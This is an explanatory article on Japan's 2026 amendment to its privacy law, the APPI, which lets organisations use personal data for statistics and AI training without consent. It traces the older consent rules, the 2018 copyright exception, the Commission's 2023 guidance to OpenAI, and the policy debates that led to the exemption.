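# Japan's 2026 privacy law amendment and the use of personal data for AI training without consent

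## What Japanese privacy law required before the amendment

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) is Japan's general privacy law for businesses and public bodies. In July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended it to let organisations share personal data, and collect sensitive data that is already public, without the consent of the people concerned. The exemption covers only statistics and AI development that produces no information about individuals. According to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), the government has until July 2028 to bring the main part of the reform into force. Until the exemption takes effect, anyone who trains a model on personal data in Japan works under the older consent rules.

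### The act and its regulator

The Diet passed the APPI in 2003, and it took full effect in April 2005. The timeline in the Commission's *個人情報保護法における規律について* (2025), a set of slides on the act's rules, shows that some local governments began writing privacy ordinances in 1975 and that a 1988 act covered the computer records of national agencies. The 2003 act extended legal duties to private companies. The APPI also applies to foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan in connection with goods or services they offer there.

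Three later amendments produced the version that applies today. In 2015 the Diet added the categories of sensitive and anonymised information because companies could by then use personal data in ways that nobody had foreseen in 2003. The same amendment introduced a duty to review the law every three years, according to the slides *令和２年改正個人情報保護法について* (2022). The 2020 amendment was the first to result from such a review. It added pseudonymised information and personally referable information, and took full effect in April 2022. In 2021 the Diet merged the separate statutes on public bodies into the APPI, and this change applied to local governments from April 2023.

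The 2026 amendment resulted from the review clause. Under the clause's 2020 wording, every three years the government must examine international trends, progress in information technology and new industries that use personal information, and act if it finds a need. The review that led to the statistics exemption began in 2023.

The regulator is the Personal Information Protection Commission ("the Commission"), which replaced a narrower body in January 2016. The prime minister appoints its chair and eight members with the Diet's consent. *個人情報保護法の基本* (2022), an introductory slide set, describes the Commission as an independent collegial body with guarantees of political neutrality. It supervised companies first, then national agencies from April 2022 and local governments from April 2023. It also writes most of the detail, in binding rules under the act, guidelines, and a long list of questions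 and answers. The answers are not law, but companies plan around them, and the pooling problem described below depends on a few of them. The Commission had no power to fine. For most breaches, a company faced criminal penalties only if it continued after an order to stop.

Under the act, individuals are supposed to hold companies to account. A company must announce its purpose for using personal data, ask for consent where the act requires it, and answer requests to correct the data or stop using it. For a public body, the main test is whether it needs the information for a legally assigned task. Article 69(2) therefore already allowed public bodies, but not companies, to hand over personal information solely for compiling statistics, unless this would unjustly harm someone's rights.

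### The categories of data

The duties that apply depend on the category of data. The definitions in the table follow the government's English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), with some terms changed for clarity.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Personal information | Information about a living person that identifies them, alone or when someone can easily match it with other information; also anything containing an individual identification code, such as a digitised bodily feature |
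| Personal data | Personal information in a database that allows searches for particular people |
| Sensitive personal information | Race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record, having been the victim of a crime, and similar facts on a cabinet list, all of which can lead to discrimination |
| Pseudonymised information | Information altered so that it identifies no one unless combined with other information |
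| Anonymised information | Information altered so that it identifies no one and nobody can restore the original |
| Personally referable information | Information about a living person that fits none of the other categories, such as cookie identifiers and browsing histories |

The law distinguishes between personal information and personal data. The rules on purpose and on sensitive facts cover personal information in any form, including a single sentence on a web page, but the rule on third-party provision (handing data to another organisation) covers only personal data.

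### Where a company needs consent

Ordinary collection does not require consent. A company must specify its purpose as precisely as it can (Article 17), must tell people that purpose or publish it (Article 21), and must not obtain information by deception (Article 20(1)). A shop that has announced that it records purchases to plan its stock can go ahead and record them. Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, contrasts this with European law, where a company starts by finding a legal ground for processing the data at all. Under the APPI, consent comes in at three specific points:

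- **Use beyond the stated purpose (Article 18).** A company may change its purpose only to one that is "appreciably linked" to the old one. A retailer that took addresses for delivery needs consent before it uses them to judge who is a good credit risk.
- **Acquiring sensitive personal information (Article 20(2)).** Here consent has to come before the company obtains the information, however harmless the intended use.
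- **Third-party provision (Article 27(1)).** Consent has to come before the data goes to anyone else, even if the recipient will use it for the same purpose.

All three rules have exceptions for cases where another law authorises the handling, someone's life, health or property is at stake, public health or the healthy development of children requires it, or a public authority needs cooperation. For emergencies and public health, the company must also show that consent is difficult to obtain. Commercial model training seems unlikely to fit any of these, apart from perhaps some medical work.

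Article 28 sets a stricter rule for transfers abroad. The person must consent specifically to a recipient in a foreign country, after the company has described that country's privacy regime and the recipient's safeguards. The company does not need this consent if the Commission has recognised the country's protection as equivalent to Japan's, or if the recipient has a system that meets the Commission's standards. Otherwise, the only exceptions to the consent requirement are the general ones in Article 27(1). Article 27's separate provision for contractors does not apply, so a Japanese company that hires an AI provider abroad must satisfy Article 28 even if the provider only follows instructions.

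Companies can normally share personally referable information, such as cookie identifiers, freely because it does not identify anyone by itself. But a recipient may hold other records that link an identifier to a named customer. If the company sharing the information expects the recipient to make that link, Article 31 requires it to check that the person has consented.

### The existing ways round consent

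Before 2026, companies had several ways to share personal data without asking each person for consent, but each had a limit that mattered for AI.

The opt-out provision in Article 27(2) lets a company share personal data if it publishes the details or notifies the people concerned, files the details with the Commission, and stops sharing a person's data when they object. The provision excludes sensitive personal information. It also excludes data that the company itself received from another company under the provision, so a buyer cannot use it to resell a dataset obtained this way.

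Universities and similar bodies are exempt from all three consent requirements when they use personal data for academic research, unless the use risks unjustly infringing someone's rights. A company may give personal data without consent to a university that needs it for research. A university may share its data with a company without consent if the two are conducting the research jointly. Research need only be part of the purpose, so some mixed projects can qualify, but a developer working alone on a product is not covered.

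A company may also share personal data without consent if it first anonymises the data and publishes what kinds of information the set contains and how it will supply them. The recipient must not try to identify anyone. Anonymisation removes detail, and once a record cannot be traced to a person, it cannot be reliably joined to that person's records elsewhere. Pseudonymised information keeps more detail, and a company can use it internally for new purposes but generally may not give it to third parties. Pseudonymisation therefore mainly helps companies that want to train on their own records.

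Finally, a business can transfer data by entrustment, which means giving it to a contractor that handles it on the business's behalf. Article 27(5) does not count the contractor as a third party, so the transfer needs no consent. The same rule applies to sensitive personal information, once the business has lawfully acquired it. Entrustment was the obvious route for most companies that buy data services, and much of the argument over AI training concerned which uses it covered.

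### A crawler that picks up posts about illness

Suppose a developer uses a web crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, to gather text for a language model. In one of the millions of posts it copies, a woman writes that her neighbour, whom she names, has started chemotherapy. Because the post reveals an identifiable person's medical history, the developer has acquired sensitive personal information, and under Article 20(2) it needed the neighbour's consent beforehand.

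Article 20(2)(vii) lifts the consent requirement for sensitive facts that the person has made public, and for those that public authorities, academic institutions, news organisations and certain others have published. The requirement still applies mostly to what private individuals write about each other, which makes up much of the internet. A crawler cannot reliably tell these posts from the ones people write about themselves.

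The law professor 栗田 (Kurita) writes in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* that, to comply, a developer would have to check each text for sensitive content, work out whom it concerned, find that person and get an answer. Kurita thinks the cost could be prohibitive, and adds that a corpus limited to people who agreed would be skewed, which could make the model less accurate. A duty that nobody can realistically meet may also encourage unlawful use.

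Kurita's more interesting argument is that someone who builds a text corpus is not trying to learn about the neighbour's cancer. The harms people fear from AI's use of personal data, such as inferring private facts, exploiting weaknesses through targeted advertising or building prejudice into scores, arise mainly when someone uses a finished system, and the law could deal with them at that stage. Kurita still holds that the law should restrict the power to refuse consent as little as possible, because that power matters to personal autonomy, which the constitution protects. The argument about purpose also depends on the technical assumption that the finished model will not repeat what the neighbour's post contained.

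A university running the same crawler for research would not have needed consent. The Commission applied the rule as written to commercial developers. Atsumi & Sakai's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* reports that in June 2023 the Commission told OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, not to collect sensitive personal information for machine learning without consent.

### Several companies that want to train one model

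In the other case, the training data comes from companies' own customer records rather than from scraping. Three retailers each hold years of these records and want an AI company to train one model of shopping habits on all of them. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 slides that demand for this kind of analysis across companies is growing.

Deleting names and addresses does not take the retailers' transfer outside the consent rule, as 渡邉 (Watanabe, 2026) explains in *統計データ作成サービスと個人情報保護法*, a law firm newsletter on statistical data services. The Commission judges whether data is personal from the position of the company providing it. If a retailer can easily match the stripped records to its own customer files, as it nearly always can, it is still transferring personal data, even if the AI company could never identify anyone. Asking customers for consent is hardly practical either, because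 such services may involve hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of people, and those who agreed would be a biased sample.

The act allows joint use, in which several organisations share data for purposes they have announced in advance. Watanabe finds it a poor fit because the participants tend to change, common purposes are hard to set beforehand, and someone has to take responsibility for managing everyone's data.

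That leaves entrustment, and here the trouble lies in what makes a contractor a contractor. The retailer has to decide how the AI company handles the data, and the AI company has to work as the retailer's assistant, with no business purpose of its own. The label on the contract does not settle the matter. In Watanabe's account, the Commission's answers put three limits on the arrangement:

- The contractor may not use the data for itself. If it does, the transfer becomes third-party provision and needs consent after all. Watanabe counts training the contractor's own AI models as use of this kind.
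- Each retailer is a separate client. A contractor that mixes their records in one database without keeping them apart may be going beyond what any of them entrusted to it.
- The contractor may not match the records person by person, to learn, for example, that a customer of one shop also buys from another. The clients cannot cure this by giving permission.

The contractor may still use data from several clients to produce a single statistic from a larger sample, as long as it does not match individuals. As a precaution, Watanabe recommends totaling each company's figures in a separate environment and then combining only the totals.

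That works well for an average or a market share, but it is less clear how the rules apply to training a model. The developer usually wants to train on individual records from all three retailers together, which looks like the mixing that the Commission warns against. Yet if nobody links customers across the sets and the result is general patterns, training also looks like the single statistic that the Commission allows. Matching customers across the sets, often the most valuable part of pooling, is not allowed either way. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)* (2026) lists the status of AI providers among the legal uncertainties that the reform seems meant to address. It also notes that the APPI has no formal counterpart to the European distinction between a controller, which decides how to use data, and a processor, which handles it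 on the controller's instructions.

Under entrustment, Article 25 also obliges each retailer to supervise the contractor, even if an industry association organised the scheme. Contracts had to be specific about training as well. The economy ministry's checklist, METI's *AIの利用・開発に関する契約チェックリスト* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of AI service: those that use a customer's input for general-purpose training, those that train on it only as far as that customer's own service requires, and those that do not train on it at all. Even a careful contract could not bring the most common commercial plan within entrustment. In that plan, the AI company keeps the trained model and sells it to others, so it would be using the retailers' data for its own business.

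## Japan's data and AI policies from 2018 to 2025

In 2018, the Diet removed copyright as an obstacle to developers copying material for AI training. It relaxed privacy law's consent rules for such training in 2026, after a warning to OpenAI, a general act on AI and two cabinet plans that called for amending the APPI.

### The copyright exception of 2018

Training a model on text or pictures involves copying them, and copying a protected work normally requires the copyright owner's permission. In 2009 Japan became the first country to make an exception for computer analysis of protected works, according to the copyright scholar Ueno. In 2018 the Diet replaced it with a wider exception, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which took effect on 1 January 2019. Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, describe the aim as promoting innovation by allowing uses that do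 not significantly affect the market for a work.

The exception lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. The article names information analysis as one such use. According to AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection*, enjoyment means satisfying a viewer's intellectual and mental desires through viewing the work or something similar. Unlike a person reading a novel for pleasure, a developer that runs it through a program to learn which words tend to occur together does not enjoy it in this sense.

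Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by Japanese lawyers, explains that the copyright exception covers commercial products as well as research, and that a company may give a dataset of works to someone else. Rightholders cannot opt out, although EU law lets them opt out of commercial data mining. The developer also does not need to have had lawful access to the work.

The main limit is a proviso that the exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. The clearest example is a database that its owner sells for AI training. A developer that copies it without paying deprives the owner of a sale.

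### How officials and courts have read it

When generative AI spread in 2023, it was unclear how Article 30-4 applied to it. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, a council of experts took up the question that July because officials did not want to wait for court precedents to accumulate. National Law Review's *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024) reports that the draft guidance drew nearly 25,000 comments. The final version, the General Understanding on AI and Copyright, came out on 15 March 2024 and does not bind the courts.

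Under the council's strict reading of the purpose test, the exception does not apply if a developer wants people to enjoy the works, even if it also wants to analyse them. AXIES, a Japanese association of universities for information technology, lists some of the uses this rules out. They include training a model further with the aim of generating works similar to those in its training data, and training on a single creator's works to generate that creator's expression. Feeding works into a retrieval system, which looks up documents when a user asks a question, is also ruled out if the aim is to produce something similar to them. These limits do not cover copying only a creator's style, because copyright protects particular expression and not style.

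The scope of the proviso is less settled. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what not to copy. According to Chambers, developers who ignore the file do not lose the Article 30-4 exception for that reason alone, but they may lose it if the owner uses the file to protect a database sold for analysis. Developers who collect data from a site they know hosts pirated copies may still be covered by the exception, but they are more likely to be liable if the finished model generates infringing material.

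Japanese courts had decided few of these questions by September 2026. The Yomiuri Shimbun group has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei have filed a joint suit against it. These cases may produce the first rulings on how the proviso applies to AI. AI companies that accept a voluntary code from August 2026 must disclose information about their training data and crawlers or explain why they cannot.

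### Why the reform left privacy law untouched

Article 30-4 removes the need for the copyright owner's permission, but the APPI protects the person the information is about. In the earlier example of a post about a neighbour's chemotherapy, the woman who wrote the post owns the copyright, and since 2019 a developer has been able to copy it for training without asking her. The developer still needs the neighbour's consent to acquire the medical facts. Copyright does not protect facts, so no copyright exception could remove the need for that consent.

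The copyright reform did not help the three retailers that want to pool their customer records. Purchase records are hardly creative works, and copyright was never the obstacle. Even when Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act permits sharing a dataset of protected works, Article 27(1) of the APPI still requires consent if the dataset counts as personal data.

The 2018 copyright exception and the later statistics exemption both depend on the developer's purpose, on the reasoning that someone looking for general patterns is not interested in a novel's story or a person's illness. They also share a weakness, because a model that memorises its training text may repeat either one. The similarity makes the 2018 reform an obvious precedent, but it does not show that the Commission modelled the later exemption on it.

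### The Commission's warning to OpenAI

The Commission issued its warning to OpenAI on 1 June 2023 and published a summary the next day. It acted under Article 147 of the APPI, which covers guidance and advice, so the warning was not an order and carried no penalty. It began by restating the consent rule for sensitive personal information, which protects people who have never used ChatGPT as well as its users. For data collected for machine learning, the Commission's summary lists four steps that OpenAI was to take:

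1. Make the necessary efforts to keep sensitive personal information out of the material it collects.
2. As soon as possible after collection, reduce whatever sensitive information may have got in, as far as it can.
3. If it still finds such information, delete it or make the person unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before it turns the material into a training dataset.
4. If the person concerned or a body such as the Commission asks it not to collect sensitive information from a particular site or third party, comply unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

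The Commission also told OpenAI not to handle sensitive information in prompts that users had excluded from training, unless it had a legitimate reason. The Commission asked OpenAI to notify both users and non-users, in Japanese, of the purposes for which it uses personal information.

The second and third steps are needed only if the developer acquires some sensitive information despite the first. Under Article 20(2), however, acquiring the information is itself the breach, and deleting it afterwards does not undo the breach. In effect, the Commission was telling OpenAI how to limit a breach it could not wholly avoid. This comes close to accepting Kurita's point that a developer cannot realistically get consent from everyone mentioned in a web corpus.

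The warning was also mild for its time. In a joint statement on generative AI, the G7 privacy regulators noted that Italy's authority had temporarily halted a service there and let it resume after improvements to transparency and individual rights. The Commission wrote that it was weighing individual rights against public benefits such as innovation and productivity.

On the same day, the Commission told Japanese businesses and public bodies that use such services to check that the provider does not train on what they enter. A business that enters personal data into a prompt without consent may break the APPI if the provider uses the data for anything other than producing the answer.

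In a July 2026 newsletter on the Diet's debate, Watanabe argues that the 2026 amendment continues the approach of the third step. He expects the Commission's detailed rules to steer companies towards deleting or disguising sensitive data before training on it, as the Commission asked OpenAI to do. The continuity seems only partial. In 2023 the Commission treated consent as the starting point and de-identification as a fallback, whereas the amendment drops the consent requirement for qualifying uses and does not generally require companies to remove names first. How much of the third step survives will depend largely on the Commission's rules and guidelines.

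### The AI Promotion Act of May 2025

The Diet passed Japan's first general law on AI, commonly called the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. Slides from the government's Digital Agency describe its aim as promoting innovation in AI while responding to the risks.

The act places most duties on the government. It must adopt a basic plan for AI (Article 18), prepare guidelines on appropriate development and use (Article 13), and investigate problems such as harm to people's rights (Article 16). A strategic headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, coordinates this work. Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no penalty for those that do not.

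The act also has no rules on the data developers may use for training, so it neither creates an exception to the consent requirements nor adds new restrictions. Chambers notes that it doesn't address intellectual property either. In late 2025, a company that trained a model on patients' records without the required consent would have been accountable under the APPI.

### The data-use policy of June 2025

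On 13 June 2025 the cabinet adopted *データ利活用制度の在り方に関する基本方針*, a basic policy on the rules and systems for using data. The policy sets out what the ministries should prepare, including new legislation, but does not itself change anyone's legal duties. It covers medicine, finance, education, transport and industry, as well as the government's own data.

The cabinet's starting point was the shrinking workforce. Japan had 73.7 million people of working age in November 2024, about 13.4 million fewer than at the peak, and the cabinet expected about 55.4 million by 2050. It saw data and AI as the way to keep the economy and public services going with fewer people. But organisations in Japan mostly used data to improve their own efficiency, often within a single department, and rarely shared it.

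The cabinet gave several reasons for this. Much work was still done on paper, old computer systems were hard to connect, and data formats differed between organisations. Companies also saw little to gain from sharing data and worried about leaking private information or trade secrets. The cabinet also listed the rule on third-party provision. It called the rule important for protecting individuals, but said some people find it less flexible than EU law in certain respects and an obstacle to linking data.

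The passage most relevant to the later amendment covers processing done only to obtain general results that no longer correspond to particular individuals. The cabinet included AI development in this category, together with other work that counts as compiling statistics. Where it expected no direct effect on people's rights, it wanted to examine suitable governance and forms of individual involvement "not bound by consent". It did not yet say what a company would have to do instead of asking for consent.

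The cabinet wanted to combine this with stricter enforcement in a single reform, because people find it increasingly hard to see how companies process their data. It wanted fines, orders and criminal penalties considered, without discouraging legitimate business. It aimed to submit a bill to the Diet soon. Medical data was treated separately, partly because Japan already had a special law on it from 2017.

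### The AI Basic Plan and the case that Japan was behind

The first plan under the AI Promotion Act, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), followed on 23 December 2025. In it, the government set the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It planned to increase the use of AI, build up domestic development, strengthen governance and prepare society for the effects on work. As part of its governance plans, it promised to roughly double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models. It also tasked the Commission with examining the consent rules for AI development that counts as generating statistics, and with aiming for an early bill to amend the APPI.

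The argument for urgency was that Japan had fallen behind. The government wrote that people did not yet actively use AI in daily life and work, and that investment and development lagged behind even some smaller economies, by a margin that grew every year. The plan contains no figures for any of this. The numbers that officials used appear in other documents:

- **Use by the public.** An earlier draft aimed to raise the share of people using AI to 50% and eventually to 80%, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025). Neither target is in the plan that the cabinet adopted.
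- **Private investment in AI.** The same draft sought about 1 trillion yen for research and development, or nearly $6.4 billion by the conversion in TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025). The adopted plan leaves this out as well.
- **Digital competitiveness.** In the June policy the cabinet cited the yearly ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, in which Japan stays low among major countries. IMD found particular weaknesses in business agility and in the ability to combine and use data.
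- **The wider economy.** Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 show companies' domestic capital investment flat at 80 to 90 trillion yen a year for three decades. Real wages per person rose about 3% over that period, against about 50% in the United States. The slides forecast that AI-related investment, in data centres for example, will triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029.

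None of these figures measures the effect of the consent rules. Investment and wages were flat long before generative AI, and people can use a chatbot regardless of what data its developer trained it on. The government said in the plan that slow adoption was a major bottleneck for development, and gave poor understanding of AI's effects and risks as an example of what held adoption back.

The case for changing the APPI rests on a narrower argument about data sharing. Japan could not match the largest countries' spending on general-purpose models, so the government hoped to compete with specialised systems built on the country's data from industry, healthcare and research. That data is scattered among many organisations. If training on it requires sharing it, and sharing personal data requires each person's consent, then the consent rule is an obstacle. This argument is plausible for a hospital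 network or a group of retailers, but less so for factory sensors, whose readings often aren't about any individual. Lifting the rule also doesn't give companies a reason to share, and the cabinet had itself listed weak incentives as a separate problem.

The government maintained this argument in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, four days after parliament enacted the amendment. The plan reported that Japan's gaps with growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. It also directed the Commission to prepare the detailed rules for the new exemption.

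### Did these measures form one strategy?

The copyright exception, the AI Promotion Act and the privacy amendment can be read as successive stages of a single plan to make Japan an easy place to train AI models. Official documents support this reading for 2025, but much less for earlier years.

In 2025 the government explicitly linked its data and AI policies. In the June policy the cabinet cited the AI Promotion Act as the basis for strengthening central coordination. The cabinet's one-page overview of the policy presents new data-sharing rules, the APPI amendment and practical projects as parts of one effort to create a cycle in which better data improves AI and wider use of AI yields more data. The AI Basic Plan, which the AI Promotion Act required, then listed the APPI bill among its measures. An official summary of a companion bill, which lets approved businesses request data held by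 the state, cites the June policy as the bill's basis.

The Commission's reform policy of 9 January 2026 has an annex of related government decisions. The annex quotes the cabinet's annual economic policy, the regulatory reform plan, the digital priority plan and the AI Basic Plan, and mentions two further strategies. It also refers to the data-use policy, but not to the 2018 copyright reform or the warning to OpenAI.

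By then, copyright policy was moving in a somewhat different direction. In the AI Basic Plan, the government promised to promote payments to content holders and to help them deal with infringement by generative AI. It did not propose to widen Article 30-4. The warning to OpenAI is even harder to explain as part of a single strategy, because the Commission was applying the consent rule that the amendment would later relax.

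The slogan about making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country predates the 2025 documents. It was already in the subtitle of the ruling party's 2024 AI white paper, according to the party's digital policy proposals, *デジタル・ニッポン2024* (2024). This is evidence of a political ambition that the government later adopted, but not of a legal design dating back to 2018.

The timing also suggests that the cabinet did not plan the privacy reform from the start. The Commission began its review of the APPI in November 2023, under the act's three-year review clause. The cabinet's working group on data use was not formed until December 2024. In its January 2026 policy, the Commission wrote that the cabinet decisions of June 2025 had taken up an amendment the Commission was already proposing.

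## How the exemption was designed, 2023 to January 2026

The Commission's case for the exemption changed during its review of the act. In June 2024 it was considering which uses of data benefit society enough to go ahead without consent. By January 2025 it was also asking whether a use directly affects anyone, a test that AI training could pass much more easily. Business groups opposed the fines that the Commission was considering alongside the exemption, and no bill reached the Diet in 2025.

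### From public benefit to direct effect

The Commission opened its three-yearly review on 15 November 2023. It heard from interested groups over the winter and from experts in the spring, and published an interim report on 27 June 2024. According to a client note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *個人情報保護委員会：3年ごと見直しの中間整理を発表* (2024), the aim then was to amend the act in 2025.

The interim report covered many topics, including children's data, data breaches and fines. The Commission based its reasoning about use without consent on benefit to society and the public interest, which also underlie the act's older exceptions. That reasoning can justify using data for research on a disease, but it gives little justification for three retailers to use data for a model of shopping habits.

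The public consultation that followed drew 2,448 comments from 1,731 organisations and individuals, according to the Commission's plan of 22 January 2025. Of these comments, 1,486 concerned generative AI and only 52 concerned fines. The electronics industry association JEITA asked the Commission to apply any tighter rules only where necessary. It argued that conscientious companies tend to read new rules strictly and so create extra work for themselves.

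Business groups also wanted the Commission to return to the basic purpose of the law before settling the details. The Commission did so in October 2024 in a list of questions, which it then put to experts and organisations. One question was whether people need any say over data that a company uses only to obtain general results. The Commission provisionally answered in the January 2025 plan that the consent rules should take account of direct effects on individuals as well as public benefit, and that AI development that counts as statistics could go ahead without consent.

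### The Commission's argument

Between October 2024 and February 2025 the Commission built up the following argument:

1. The act uses notice and consent so that people can watch what a company does with their data and press it to change.
2. People can hardly keep watch once the company has passed the data to someone else, so the act generally requires consent before third-party provision.
3. This oversight matters when a use may affect the person, for example when a company scores or targets them. It matters much less when the company wants only general results.
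4. Companies increasingly want to pool their data and analyse it together, and statistics that no longer correspond to particular people are unlikely to harm anyone.
5. The law can therefore drop consent, as long as other rules guarantee that companies use the data only for statistics.

If consent is a way of supervising companies, it has little purpose where nobody stands to be harmed, but even a harmless use needs permission if people have a right to decide what happens to information about them. The Commission acknowledged in October that someone could defend consent as a right, but treated this as a separate question from supervising companies.

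The guarantee in the last step also has to cover the period before any statistics exist. The statistics may be harmless, but to make them the recipient must first hold the underlying records, often with names attached, and it could leak those records or use them for something else.

Between 21 November and 5 December 2024 the Commission's staff put the questions to 11 experts and 17 organisations. The organisations included Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, and consumer groups such as Shufuren, the housewives' federation. The staff's summary does not attribute views by name. Some participants regarded personal data as the individual's property, to share or withhold for any use. Others accepted limits on that control where society needs the data or where asking the individual is too burdensome.

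On generative AI, most participants saw no need to involve the individual. They reasoned that training produces parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that these contain no personal information. AI specialists added that one person's refusal barely changes the model, while finding and deleting everything about that person in the training data is extremely hard. They thought it more realistic to control the model's output. A minority still wanted people to have a say in whether developers train on their data.

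Participants who were willing to drop the consent requirement agreed that other safeguards had to replace it, such as transparency, limits on what the data could be used for, and privacy impact assessments, in which a company examines a project's risks before starting it. The Commission accepted this idea but chose a fairly short list of safeguards.

### The footnote on AI and the changing conditions

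The Commission first set out the exemption in detail in a paper of 5 February 2025. It proposed removing the consent requirement for providing personal data to third parties, and for collecting sensitive personal information that is already public, when the purpose is "creating statistical information and the like". AI appears only in a footnote, which extends this phrase to "AI development and the like that can be classified as compiling statistics". The Commission did not explain how to tell whether AI development meets that description.

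The February paper already contained the main conditions. The Commission revised them in March 2025 and again in January 2026, in its reform policy and the slides explaining it.

| Point | February 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Names of the organisations involved and the statistical work planned | Same |
| Agreement between provider and recipient | In writing, stating that the data is only for statistics | Same |
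| Use for anything else | Banned | Banned |
| Passing the data on | Banned | Banned, but an organisation that collects public sensitive data may share it under the exemption |
| Sharing beyond the provider's original purpose | Not addressed | Allowed |
| Recipient's acquisition of sensitive data from the provider | Not addressed | Allowed |
| Scope | Commission rules to set the details | Only what Commission rules specify as unlikely to harm people |
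| Administrative fine for misuse | Undecided | Included |

The March revision, reproduced in the Commission's slides of April 2025, made the exemption considerably more useful to developers. One company could now crawl the web, collect posts such as the one about the neighbour's chemotherapy, and supply them to another company for training. The revision also clarified that a recipient could acquire sensitive information from a provider without consent. That information need not be public, so the exemption could cover a hospital's records as well as public posts.

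In January, by contrast, the Commission added plans to confine the exemption to low-risk cases and to fine companies that abused it. Its slides give two examples of abuse: selling the data on without turning it into statistics, and using it to deliver advertising for clients.

### What experts and organisations said in 2025

By 16 April 2025, eight experts and 22 organisations had commented on the new proposals. They included Keidanren, the consumer groups, and two organisations that had not taken part in the late-2024 hearings, the Japan Federation of Bar Associations and the Japan Medical Association. The Commission's digest of the comments lists the respondents and gives a good picture of the disagreements, but does not identify who made each comment.

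Several commenters who supported the exemption wanted it to be broad. One argued that AI technology, including generative AI, is basically equivalent to statistics, so the Commission should spell out only the exceptions. Others worried about the conditions, because a company testing a new business idea might not want to reveal its partners, and an announcement could attract bad press even if the project posed little risk. Some asked to describe recipients in general terms instead of naming each one, and to have a recipient's standard terms count as the written agreement.

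One of these comments does not fit easily with the Commission's reasoning. The commenter wanted developers to be able to use shared data, but warned that completely removing personal information from a trained model is said to be difficult. If even a trace disqualified the model, developers would have to anonymise the data first, which might reduce the model's accuracy. Most participants in the hearings had accepted training without consent because they assumed that the parameters contain no personal information.

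The objections came from several directions:

- **Medical confidentiality.** One commenter contrasted the strict handling of records in ordinary care with a proposal that could let named, sensitive records leave a hospital without consent. Companies with little understanding of security might receive them, and patients might lose trust in their doctors. The commenter also asked who would check that the results no longer corresponded to individuals.
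- **Control over one's own information.** Some commenters held that nobody should use personal information without the person's knowledge, and called the proposal premature. They wanted the government to license or register the companies involved.
- **Missing safeguards.** One commenter welcomed the general direction but wanted people to receive notice, to be able to opt out and to have a right to see what a company held. Another wanted independent certification of recipients, because a company that never meant to obey the rules could otherwise take part.
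- **Profiling.** The Commission had made direct effect on individuals its test, yet it put off rules on profiling, where a company analyses data to predict someone's traits or behaviour. A commenter found this inconsistent, since profiling can affect people directly. The Commission was using the test to remove consent requirements but not to add protection.

The profiling objection seems the hardest to answer. Kurita's case for relaxing the training rules, for example, relied on the law being able to deal with harmful uses of the finished system.

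One commenter proposed a different rule, modelled on European law. Companies would weigh their need for the data against the harm to the person's control over it, and could go ahead without consent if the need justified the harm. This would cover uses beyond statistics, but each company would have to make and defend its own judgement. The Commission kept to a list of specific exceptions.

Fumio Shimpo, a law professor whom the Commission consulted, argues in 新保 (2025), *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和7年改正に向けた考察*, that the exemption has a reasonable basis because statistical use carries a relatively low risk for individuals. He also argues that developers cannot realistically prove that a large dataset contains no sensitive information, so the rules should assume that it does.

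Shimpo asks whether the exemption covers further training of an existing model, or learning from what users type into a finished system. He thinks a retrieval system that looks up individual customers should clearly fall outside it. He is also unsure whether the exemption would lift the separate consent rules for transfers abroad and for personally referable information such as web-tracking data.

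### The dispute over fines

The Commission asked a separate expert panel to consider fines and collective lawsuits. The panel met seven times between July and December 2024. In its report of 25 December, it set out the arguments for and against both, along with possible designs, but did not settle whether Japan should adopt either.

Supporters of fines argued that a company could usually break the rules, stop when the Commission ordered it to, and keep what it had earned. One commenter pointed to consumer law, where a business had paid a criminal fine of 3 million yen and kept billions of yen in improper profits. Another thought that global companies might give people in Japan less protection if violations cost more elsewhere.

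Business opponents gave several reasons:

- Fines would discourage companies from using data lawfully, at a time when Japan had tightened protection without building a good framework for data use.
- The panel had no shared idea of the "malicious" cases it wanted to deter. If the real problem was brokers who sell lists of names to criminals, the law could target them.
- Nobody had shown which violations existing measures failed to deter, or which of those a fine would prevent.

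A supporter of fines responded to the claim that they would discourage data use by pointing to the United States, which uses data more than any other country and also imposes civil penalties for privacy violations. The comparison shows that large-scale data use can coexist with penalties. It is weaker evidence of how fines would affect a cautious Japanese company that is unsure what the rules allow, which is the problem JEITA had described.

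Businesses opposed collective lawsuits just as strongly. Under the proposal, approved consumer organisations could ask a court to stop a violation or seek compensation for many victims together. Supporters argued that victims of a leak rarely sue alone because each has little to gain. Opponents replied that outsiders can judge a misleading advertisement far more easily than a company's internal handling of data, and they feared demands based on mere suspicion. They also wanted to see first how a recent change to the general law on collective compensation worked.

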